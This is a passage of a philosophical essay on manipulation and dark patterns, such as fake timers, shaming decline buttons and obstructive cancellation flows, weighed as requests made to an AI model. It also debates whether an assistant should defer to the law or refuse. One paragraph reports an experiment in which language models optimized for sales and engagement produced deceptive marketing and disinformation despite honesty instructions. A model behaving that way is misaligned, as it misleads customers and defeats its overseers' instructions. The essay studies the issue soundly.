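Noggle raises a further difficulty for the manipulator's standard. Dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, and it is unclear whose opinion of the reasons it gives should count. Checkout pages often present the same problem. A manager asks for more sales, a copywriter drafts ten buttons, and the company keeps the one that performs best in a trial. Perhaps none of them has a view about whether customers ought to feel ashamed. An assistant reviewing a design therefore does better with the objective standard, since it can often check whether a deadline is real but can rarely check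 what a whole company believes. The company's beliefs matter more in deciding how much to blame it.

Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also amends the account. It keeps the idea that the manipulated person falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, but adds that she must do so in ways "typically not in her self-interest", or probably not in her interest on this occasion. This matters when a distortion helps someone. Gorin describes a doctor who words a risk to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits her own considered judgement. If the wording distorts her sense of the risk, Noggle's formula seems to count it as manipulation. Barnhill's definition gives a less clear answer, since the distortion helps this patient but being swayed by wording may not usually help patients. Gorin calls it manipulation and thinks it is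 not wrong.

One problem with Barnhill's amendment is that people still argue about whether well-meant nudges are manipulative even after agreeing that the nudges help, which would be puzzling if helping settled the matter. The amendment changes little for most checkout pages, because the faults they induce usually cost the customer money. It would matter more for the streaks in request B if an exaggerated dread of missing a day got people to meditate and meditating left them better off.

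### Sunstein's test of reflective choice

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers everything people call manipulation. He writes that it is often, though not always, a kind of trickery, and that it treats people "as tools or fools". The book's opening chapter, *Defining Manipulation*, provisionally defines it as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

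An earlier version of this view shows how it leaves most nudges out. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) called an influence manipulative if it did not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity to reflect. Sunstein chose the word to leave some room, because countless choices depend partly on things that people never reflect on. Bill reminders and calorie labels easily pass this test because they give people information to reflect on, while subliminal advertising clearly fails. His borderline cases include a website redesigned to attract customers to the most expensive products, which is close to what the meditation company wants from its checkout page. The 2025 book reaches a similar verdict on nudges in general. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, concludes that most are not manipulative but some "cross the line".

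The definition works well at the extremes but gives less help with defaults. Automatic enrolment succeeds largely because employees do not reflect, so a defender has to explain why it respects their capacity to do so. Being able to opt out is part of the answer, but customers can deselect the annual plan too. Sunstein's suggestion in the 2015 article that the mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is more useful here. Few employees would feel betrayed on learning why their employer had enrolled them in a pension. A customer who learned that the timer restarted would feel betrayed, and rightly, because it showed her false information. Deciding when such a feeling is justified still requires identifying what was faulty in the influence.

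### Nagging and obstruction

None of this fits the six cancellation screens very well. A subscriber who gives up at the fourth screen doesn't have to believe anything false. She may have correctly worked out that finishing would be more trouble than another month's fee is worth. Her irritation is also appropriate. Nagging raises the same difficulty, because a parent who finally buys the phone may understand the situation perfectly.

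Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it and could refuse, but he agrees because refusing would be awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver reserve the term coercion for incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them, and six screens are far weaker than that.

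Obstruction also differs from nagging because it changes the person's situation and may leave her state of mind unchanged. Noggle illustrates the difference with a story by Joel Rudinow. When an admitting officer refuses Smith a bed in a psychiatric clinic, Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down and take him back to the clinic, which admits him. Smith deceives the police about the danger he is in. He does not need to deceive the officer, whom he told about his plan beforehand, because he leaves the officer no workable alternative. Noggle compares the tactic used on the police to a trick and the one used on the officer to a trap, and suggests that they may be different things with the same name.

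The cancellation flow mostly works by making it hard for subscribers to leave. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a short summary of his book, Sunstein calls such "easy in, hard out" designs "manipulation on steroids". His definition supports this less clearly than he suggests, since a subscriber who gives up may have deliberated well about a choice that the company made worse. Sunstein is more careful in the book's preface, where he calls needless friction "sludge" and says that the problem of sludge extends beyond the problem of manipulation.

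The concept of pressure also needs a limit, or it would cover every reminder and every "Are you sure?" message. One confirmation screen makes cancelling slightly harder, but it protects people who pressed the wrong button. If a cancellation process has six screens, the other five would need a similar justification.

Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. The obvious next step is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Rudinow proposed something like this in 1978, though he counted pressure only when it played on a supposed weakness in the target. The combined view covers the timer, the shaming button and the six screens, but it does not explain what they have in common.

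Noggle's recent answer, the "Mistake Account" of 2025, is that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people into a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. This fits a subscriber who knows she should finish cancelling but closes the page because she is tired, but not the one who calculated that going on was not worth the trouble. Both faced the same screens, so if the design counts as manipulative for only one of them, the account seems to have missed something about the design.

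Other philosophers doubt that a definition is possible or necessary. Barnhill has argued that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. An assistant can likewise tell the client that the timer gives a false deadline and that the extra screens serve only to tire people out, without first deciding whether they count as manipulation.

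### Warm colours and the reasons in a nudge

The bypass-or-subvert view is too narrow when taken literally, but it becomes much too broad if "bypassing reason" means using any influence that is not rational. A checkout page has to have colours and a typeface, and these can affect how people feel about buying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. One smart outfit is weak evidence of what someone is like from day to day, but it would be odd to call wearing it manipulation. A designer who gives the meditation app a warm background and elegant lettering is doing much the same thing. If this counted as manipulation, the assistant could not design any page without manipulating people.

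One reply is that such choices need not make anyone's thinking worse. Good typography makes the terms easier to read, and a restful background suits a relaxation app. But a design that shows the price in large dark type and the renewal terms in pale grey draws attention away from something that matters to the choice. Noggle's account counts misdirected attention as a fault, so it applies to this use of type but not to the background.

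In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy (2019) argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. These processes may be quick and unconscious, but that does not make them irrational. Levy therefore rejects the assumption, shared by critics and defenders of nudges, that nudges bypass reasoning. Critics say this bypassing threatens autonomy, and defenders answer that it is unavoidable.

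The order of names on a ballot seems a hard case for Levy. Candidates at the top gain a small advantage, although the order is usually alphabetical or random. But people who write lists often put the best things first, so a voter who knows little about the candidates is following a sensible habit when she treats the top place as a recommendation, even though it misleads her here. Levy's later book *Bad Beliefs* develops this idea as higher-order evidence, which includes evidence about what other people think rather than about the matter itself.

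This argument fits defaults better than ballots, because somebody usually chose the default. Madrian and Shea thought employees stayed at the 3% contribution rate partly because they took it as the company's advice. A new employee who knows little about pensions and assumes her employer has looked into them is reasoning well enough.

The argument does not explain everything that defaults do. In the advance directive experiment, the ticks affected people's answers even when they knew the ticks were random and so not advice. Levy could say that a process that normally responds to reasons misfired. That may be true, but then we cannot tell whether a particular nudge gave someone a reason just by knowing that it worked through a reasoning process.

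Levy's argument also fails when the implied recommendation is insincere. If a ticked box works as advice, a company that ticks it only because it earns more is giving advice it does not believe. In a comment on Sunstein's 2015 article, Posner (2016) describes a manipulator as someone who sees that the other party has brought incorrect assumptions to a transaction and does not correct them. Here, the customer wrongly assumes that the company ticked the box because the plan suits most people. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees with Levy that nudged people can reason well, but points out that designers can rely on this to have people guide themselves towards the designers' ends. Levy's argument is therefore a good defence of honest defaults, but it makes insincere ones look worse because it implies that they are close to lying.

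### A low-stock notice, true and false

Suppose the meditation company also sells cushions, and its shop displays "Only 3 left" beside one of them. In the first version, the warehouse has three left and the next delivery is a month away, while in the second it has four hundred.

A shopper may reason the same way in both versions. She wants the cushion, believes it may soon sell out, and buys it today instead of comparing prices first. If manipulation had to bypass reasoning altogether, neither notice would be manipulative. Distinguishing them requires looking at the premises she reasons from.

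The true notice gives her a fact that bears on when to buy. If she feels hurried, the feeling fits her situation, because waiting could mean going without for a month. On Noggle's account, neither her belief nor her feeling is faulty, and on Sunstein's definition, the notice gives her something she can deliberate about. The notice does put some pressure on her, but the pressure comes from the shortage, which the company did not invent to hurry her. Some people may want a thing more simply because it is scarce, and a designer who made the notice flash to increase that effect would be encouraging a faulty desire. A plain line of text beside the price does little to encourage it.

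The false notice gives her a false belief and an unfounded sense of urgency. On Noggle's account, it is manipulation by both the manipulator's standard and the objective one, since the company knows its own stock. It is also a lie. It interferes with her aims too, because she wanted the best price and stopped looking for it to avoid a shortage that did not exist. Only the second notice deserves condemnation, though someone with a vague sense that urgency is bad would condemn both.

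The assistant can often tell whether it is building an honest low-stock notice or a deceptive one. An honest notice takes its number from the stock records and disappears when a delivery arrives. If the company asks for a random number between two and five, regardless of what is in the warehouse, the assistant can tell that the notice is deceptive without guessing the company's motive. Cases are harder to judge when the company makes a misleading number true, for example by releasing cushions three at a time.

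### Two preselected plans

The company's preselected annual plan looks the same whether or not it is a good recommendation. Suppose it costs $60 and the monthly plan costs $10 a month, so the annual plan is cheaper for anyone who stays more than six months. The annual plan is a good recommendation if most subscribers still use the app after a year, but a bad one if most stop during the second month, because the monthly plan would have cost them $20.

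A customer who knew how long people like her usually stayed would probably choose the annual plan in the first version and the monthly plan in the second. Levy's argument therefore supports the first default. Someone who reads the tick as "this suits most people" has received true information in a compact form. In the second version that information is false, and the company knows this if it has seen its own figures. The trickery account gives the same answer, and so does Barnhill's amendment, since the mistake costs a typical customer $40. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) lists automatic enrolment in programs that take people's money among the first practices a law should forbid. Both versions put almost no pressure on the customer, because changing the plan takes one click.

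Some customers will keep the annual plan because they never get round to changing it, not because they take the pre-ticked box as advice. Levy's defence does not cover them, since the default gave them no reason to choose it. But in the first version most of them end up with the plan they would have picked after thinking about it, while in the second most do not.

A default can also fail this comparison when nobody has manipulated anyone. For example, few employees chose the 3% pension rate when they had to pick one themselves, so it is a doubtful recommendation, but the company may have meant it as a cautious starting point. If so, the company did nothing manipulative by the manipulator's own standard, though it still had a good reason to change the rate once it saw the figures.

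The assistant cannot tell from the code which version the annual plan belongs to, as it can with the stock notice. It has to ask how long subscribers stay and what they choose when the page shows both prices and preselects neither. Sales from the existing page are poor evidence that customers prefer the annual plan, because many will have kept the option the company preselected.

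## The view that the test is whose interests the design serves

A preselected annual plan helps customers who stay for a year and costs the others money, though both groups see the same page. This suggests judging a design by whose interests it serves. Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges does this by requiring that a nudge make people better off "as judged by themselves". They offer the standard as a guide to good nudging, not as a definition of manipulation. It also does not apply to every nudge, because many exist to reduce harm to other people, as Sunstein (2016) points out in *As Judged by Themselves*.

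### Before the choice, after it, or fully informed

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts that the phrase in the title is ambiguous. It could mean people's judgement before the nudge, their judgement after it, or the judgement they would make with all the relevant information and no biases.

All three often agree. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. He already wanted to take the pills before the messages started, he is glad of the messages afterwards, and more information would hardly change his mind.

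Jonathan's case is harder. He liked talking on the phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. The warnings went against his judgement at the time, but he now approves of them.

Relying on the later judgement is also a problem, because the default can shape that judgement. Suppose a default puts Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and does not want to switch. If the default had put her in an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have liked that one instead. Her approval therefore cannot show which default was better. Sunstein admits that this is not entirely comforting and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

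In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard seems to allow a designer to discount both Jonathan's old habit and Mary's easy contentment, but the designer has to know what Mary would choose if she were ideally informed.

### People with no settled preference

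The economist Robert Sugden doubts that there is always an answer to whose interests a design serves. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he argues that Thaler and Sunstein picture each person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. In this picture, removing the errors would leave the agent's true preferences. Sugden finds no psychological basis for it and no independent way to say what counts as an error.

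In the school cafeteria example, Carolyn could try to arrange the food so that people take what they would have taken if they had reasoned without error. But if the display also affects what clear-headed people choose, she can't use that standard to pick an arrangement. In Sunstein's version, a customer named Gretchen knowingly eats high-calorie lunches and enjoys them. When her employer moves the salads to the front, she eats salad and enjoys that too, and neither choice is a mistake.

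Sugden also suspects that people who appeal to error-free preferences substitute their own preferences for those of the people being nudged. He imagines Jane, an overweight customer who knows what dieticians advise and usually picks the cream cake. She might say that she always resolves not to and then can't resist, in which case a nudge would help her do what she wants. But she might equally say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that expert advice keeps changing, or that all her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. Some of these reasons are poor, but Jane doesn't admit to a mistake in any of them. In that case, someone who nudges her towards the fruit is acting on their own judgement of what is good for her. Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how many people would admit to a self-control problem, which is a question for surveys and experiments.

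Sunstein replies that the standard still rules out some designs, even where it doesn't identify a single best one. If Gretchen disliked the salad, the new layout would fail the standard. For the remaining cases, he recommends studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people select when they have to choose actively.

Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, answers that even approval after the event may not last. In the paper's example, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stressed how much he had to lose without it. Shortly before surgery, he reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. His judgement depends on which description he is considering, so it can't settle which one the doctor should have used.

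Sugden seems right about Thomas, and many visitors to a checkout page probably have no firmer view about billing periods. The objection is much weaker for the six cancellation screens in request A, because a subscriber who opens the cancellation page has usually made up her mind, and the screens work against that preference. The objection also doesn't excuse a company that steers undecided customers towards its most profitable plan, since the company cannot claim to be serving a settled preference they don't have.

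### Choosing a method only because it works

The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation by how someone chose a method of influence, which avoids having to work out what the targets would ideally prefer. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Klenk sets two conditions. The manipulator aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Klenk called this influence "careless" but later changed the word to "indifferent". In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk explains that "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether their target sees her reasons.

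Klenk compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. A manipulator may use excellent arguments, but only because they happen to work on this audience. A picture or a show of feeling can reveal reasons without any argument, if it helps someone recognize and respond to a reason she has.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, turns the idea into two conditions for honest influence. The method must reveal reasons, and the influencer would have dropped it if it had not. Influence that fails either condition is manipulation. The company that used sound articles about sleep to sell a worthless supplement revealed reasons, but it would have used the articles even if they had not. The account also covers pressure, which is hard to explain if manipulation is defined as trickery, because companies don't add a fifth cancellation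 screen to help subscribers see a reason to stay.

### A winning design that nobody intended

Companies often choose designs by A/B testing, in which they show different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and count which version sells more. Brignull has described tools that run such a test and then automatically install the winning version. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, cites these tools to argue that manipulation does not require an intention to trick anybody.

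Suppose the meditation company enters ten wordings into the tool for the button that declines its offer. One reads "No thanks, I'll keep the free version" and sells some subscriptions by reminding visitors that the paid version offers more. Another reads "No thanks, I don't need peace of mind" and sells more by embarrassing people. The tool records how many people subscribe but not why, so it installs the second button. Nobody set out to make customers ashamed, so it is hard to identify anyone who attempted trickery, as the trickery account requires. On Klenk's account, the company manipulated its customers because it wanted an effective button and did not care how the button worked.

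*DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, shares Brignull's view that intent separates a dark pattern from accidental poor design. The winning button fits neither description. It is on the page because it shames people effectively, so it is not an accident either. Klenk therefore looks at a design's function. A page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping subscribers in, whether or not any particular employee planned it that way. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarize a similar argument by Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues that manipulation by systems built to maximize engagement is more like collective action than any one person's plan.

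Language models can go wrong in the same way when developers optimize them for results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models produced such deception even when explicitly told to stay truthful. Real customers may react differently from simulated ones, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on an instruction in the brief to "keep it honest" when sales alone determine which text is used.

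This does not make A/B testing wrong in itself. If someone removes every misleading or shaming button before the test begins, the winning button succeeds partly because of the information it gives customers. An assistant that writes the ten candidates can leave those buttons out.

### One message sent for two purposes

A single message can be innocent or manipulative depending on why someone sends it. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give an example from a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. An AI agent tells its user to stand up. This may serve her interests if the agent is responding to vital signs that suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent is mainly trying to meet an insurer's requirements for her behaviour.

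Someone who saw only the message could not tell the two cases apart, because the wording is the same. She may have been sitting too long in both cases, so the message need not give her a false belief. A defender of the hidden-influence view can object that she does not know about the insurer, but adding a line such as "This counts towards your insurer's activity target" would meet that objection.

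The timing of the messages would also still differ. If she sprains her ankle, an agent acting for her sake stops telling her to stand, while one acting for the insurer continues until she has met the target. She might need months to notice the pattern, but a programmer could see it at once in the rule that triggers the message.

Klenk raises the same issue about the meditation app Headspace. Its reminders could be meant to increase engagement "no matter what", or to show users that they have reasons to meditate, and only the first purpose makes them manipulative. In practice a company usually has both purposes. An insurer saves money when its customers stay healthy, so it may sincerely want them to stand up. The revealing cases are those where the company's interests conflict with the user's, such as the sprained ankle, or an app that prompts a subscriber to meditate again when they have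 done enough for the day.

### Manipulating people for their own good

Benevolent manipulation seems to exist, which suggests that serving someone's interests is not enough to make an influence legitimate. Klenk counts a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food in the best position as a manipulator, because the manager chose the position for its effect and not to help the children understand anything. The children may well be better off by their own judgement, so the arrangement can meet Thaler and Sunstein's standard and still be manipulative.

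The best reply is to separate whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation* places Klenk among those who object to the act itself, even when its consequences are good. Klenk's own papers are milder. They treat an influence as either manipulative or not, but treat the wrongness of manipulation as a matter of degree, and they allow that manipulation by parents of small children, and even between lovers, may be acceptable. Klenk leaves open whether people may willingly adopt a health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics.

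For an assistant deciding what to build, whether a design is wrong matters more than whether it is called manipulative, and Thaler and Sunstein's standard helps answer the first question. A subscriber who turns on nagging reminders because she knows she will otherwise skip a day has judged for herself, in advance, that they are good for her. If the company sends them because it thinks meditation is good for her, she has made no such judgement, and the company's good intentions do not replace it.

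### Selling for profit

Shops do no wrong by wanting to make money, and a rule against designs that serve their makers would condemn nearly all commerce. Klenk's account avoids this result by allowing people to want something for themselves. A marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine is not manipulating its readers, even if the marketer doesn't care about their lives, because the poster works by showing them reasons.

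Klenk concedes, however, that his account still makes very many economic interactions manipulative, because sellers often do not aim to reveal buyers' reasons. He answers that manipulation is not always wrong. This keeps the account consistent, but calling a design manipulative then gives an assistant little guidance. A shop might describe its goods accurately only because the law punishes false descriptions. It fails Klenk's first condition because it would lie if lying were profitable, yet its customers can reason well from the descriptions. For everyday commercial work, the better guide is the second condition, whether the page actually helps people see their reasons. The seller's attitude matters more when the assistant is writing one part of a longer plan, as with the articles about sleep.

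An assistant may also have to be stricter than a human copywriter. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet higher standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another, because of a concern that language models could deceive and manipulate on an unprecedented scale. If that is right, the fact that every other shop uses the same tactics is a weak defence of a page an assistant wrote.

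### What an assistant can tell from a brief

An assistant cannot observe a client's motives, and Klenk agrees that aims are not directly visible. The text of a message is not enough to identify them either, since "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk tentatively suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons to this person. A gap between the two is a sign of indifference.

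This comparison is unusually easy for an assistant because it can write the other version itself. For request C, it could draft a chat agent that asks why the subscriber is leaving, mentions the cheaper plan if the reason is money, and cancels as soon as she confirms. If the company then deletes the cancelling step, the assistant has learned something about the company's purpose without guessing. A client can lie about why it wants a feature more easily than it can hide the rules and targets that the assistant has to program.

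The metric a design optimizes can indicate whose interests it serves. The brief for the retention agent might measure success by the number of cancellations prevented. That number goes up when a subscriber learns about a plan that suits her better, and also when she gives up in frustration. Counting subscribers who stay and still use the app a month later would separate many of these cases, though habitual use doesn't prove that they benefit. If the company insists on the first metric after hearing about the second, it probably doesn't care whether subscribers stay because they found a better plan or because they gave up on cancelling.

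**Would informed users choose this?** Sunstein suggests looking at what informed, active choosers pick, which is more practical than imagining an ideal customer. Given Sugden's objection, the assistant should not rely on an ideal customer anyway, because that customer is likely to share the client's opinions or the assistant's own. In request B, the company could explain the streak during sign-up, including the reset to zero, and let people turn it on. If few do, the company has little basis for saying its users want to be steered this way.

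**Does the client lose if users understand?** "Understand" here has to mean understanding only the design and the offer, because even an honest shop loses a sale when a customer discovers a cheaper rival, and nobody expects it to advertise the rival's prices. If most subscribers leave during the second month, the company makes $40 from a typical customer's mistake in keeping the preselected annual plan, and it would lose that money by explaining the plan honestly. But if most stay for a year, a customer who knew this would choose the annual plan anyway, so the company would lose nothing by telling her why it was preselected.

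## The view that the assistant should build whatever the law allows

The most deferential view is that the client decides what to build, the legislature decides what is forbidden, and the assistant builds anything legal the client asks for, regardless of whose interests the design serves. If the meditation company wants a button that shames people for declining, and no law forbids one, the assistant writes it. The assistant may warn that the wording could annoy customers, as a good employee would, but it does the work either way.

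### The case for deference

End users have no say in the meditation company's brief, but they elect the legislators who write the law and can vote them out, which they can't do with the staff of an AI company. Legislators also hear from businesses and consumer groups.

The European Union's proposed ban on many dark patterns illustrates how much more work can go into drawing a legal line than into an assistant's few-second decision about a checkout page. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes an evaluation of how the EU's consumer laws worked between 2017 and 2023. The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, then consulted the public from July to October 2025, according to a timeline by the law firm Goodwin (2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can now amend or reject the proposal.

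Another argument is about power. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a defence of the company's public rulebook for its models, says that if OpenAI trained them to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A client whose designer refuses to make a shaming button can hire another with different scruples, but when a widely used model refuses, every business that relies on it gets the same refusal and none of them can appeal.

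OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. This seems right for a lawful trade that people disagree about. The example is a weaker precedent for request A, because a resetting timer works only by misleading people, which a tobacco company doesn't have to do to sell cigarettes.

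Another reason for deference is that the assistant often knows too little to judge. OpenAI notes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere. For example, whether the preselected annual plan is good advice depends on how long subscribers stay, which the company knows but the assistant does not. A refusal might therefore block a default that helps customers.

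OpenAI also argues that explicit policies make a model's behaviour more predictable. Two companies that send the same brief should get the same page, and a company planning a product needs to know in advance what its tools will do. But this argument supports written rules in general, whoever writes them. An AI company could publish a rule that its models never code a countdown timer that restarts, and clients would find the effects of that rule easier to predict than those of most statutes. The case for letting the law draw the line therefore rests mainly on the legislature's mandate and the danger of concentrated power.

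### OpenAI's Model Spec and its exception for manipulation

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) applies this view by ranking instructions. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could violate laws. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses that build on its models) and then from users. Developers get "broad latitude" because OpenAI trusts that those who put overly restrictive rules on end users will lose out to competitors.

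That trust in competition makes sense for a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything but shoes, since annoyed users will notice and go elsewhere. Competition is a weaker check on a six-screen cancellation flow. Customers discover the screens when they try to leave, long after they compared the app with its rivals, and a company may earn more by making it hard to leave.

The ranking also leaves out the people a design affects. In requests A and B, the meditation company's customers never talk to the model, so they give it no instructions and have no place in the ranking. In request C, they would be users of the finished agent, but the company's instructions would outrank theirs.

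The Spec does limit this deference, however. In its red lines, which apply to every deployment, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. A checkout page that thousands of people see influences people at scale, so the red line, read literally, could cover much of request A. OpenAI seems to have had graver things in mind, since the same sentence mentions eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI does not define manipulation there, so a model would need some definition of it to apply the red line.

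OpenAI has since revised the document. An August 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), dealt largely with teenagers and with false premises in questions. OpenAI announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, saying it had reorganized the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz also noticed that the explanation of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", which brings the Spec slightly closer to the purely legal view.

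Other changes give end users more weight. One of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That surely includes a subscriber stuck on the fourth cancellation screen. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

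The new version also describes how a model can disagree without taking over. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for the person's, and asks it to raise overlooked consequences and help the person reflect. The same approach applies to developers, so an assistant could tell the meditation company that trapped subscribers leave bad reviews, offer a two-screen version, and build six screens if the company still wanted them. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules with the greater emphasis on character in the constitution that Anthropic, a rival developer, wrote for its Claude models.

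### What European law already forbids

An assistant that follows only the law would still refuse part of request A if the company had customers in Europe. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, it is always unfair to falsely state that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to rush the consumer into a decision. The resetting timer does this. The directive also covers traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it.

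Two newer laws explicitly address manipulation but have little effect on the meditation company. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and a company selling its own subscriptions is not one. Article 5 of the AI Act covers AI systems, so it could apply to the retention agent in request C but not to an ordinary web page that an assistant coded. It also applies only when the harm is significant, and an unwanted month's subscription would rarely qualify.

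| Provision | Whom it covers | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any trader selling to EU consumers | Misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices, with a list of practices that are always unfair | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair free and informed decisions | In force, except for practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law covers |
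| AI Act, Article 5 | Those who supply or use AI systems | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Any trader with an online interface | Interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

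### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close most of that gap, but Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. The act would replace the 2005 directive, which each country had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The existing list of unfair practices would carry over, so the timer would remain illegal.

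The main addition for interface designers is Article 10. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes its ban on interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would cover the meditation company's shaming button and cancellation flow if they count as manipulation or materially distort what customers do. Because the design need only be "likely" to deceive or manipulate, an authority could act without finding a customer whom the page had misled.

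Article 10 also refers to a new blacklist, in Part III of Annex I, of deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. A draft leaked two days before publication contained ten such designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The proposal would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reported, so the company could not put "Only 3 left" beside a cushion when it had four hundred. This kind of rule is ideal for a deferential assistant, which can compare the brief with the list and refuse what matches without any theory of manipulation.

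The Commission could add designs to the blacklist, or otherwise modify it, through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself under powers granted by the legislature. This would make the list quicker to update, but elected legislators would no longer have to vote for each new ban.

Article 5(3) of the 2005 directive changes the test for vulnerable consumers. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable to it, authorities judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. The directive attributes this vulnerability to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal would replace infirmity with disability and add any misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to cloud the consumer's judgement. A bereaved person who downloads a meditation app might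 qualify, though someone who has had one bad night's sleep probably would not. The company would have to consider more carefully whether to use a retention agent that reminds grieving subscribers how much they need support.

Other articles limit personalization, though less than the Commission's analysis recommended. Article 12 would ban advertising targeted by profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data, which under EU data protection law includes health data. The impact assessment's preferred option also included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that this ban does not appear in Article 12. Suppose the meditation company guessed from a visitor's browsing that she was sleeping badly and rearranged its prices for her.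 The company could argue that its guess was not health data and that a price page is not an advertisement, and an assistant would struggle to predict whether a court would agree.

Request B falls under the proposal's rules on addictive design, which are less strict for adults than the blacklist is. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would ban loot boxes (in-game purchases with random contents) for minors and let people turn off addictive features. If streaks and random rewards counted as addictive features, the company could apparently still offer them to adults, as long as adults could turn them off.

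That remedy depends on people using the switch. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. The pension experiment described earlier supports her objection, since three quarters of the participants kept the settings their employer had chosen. A feature that starts switched on and has an off switch is also an opt-out. Starting it switched off, so that users had to turn it on, would protect many more people.

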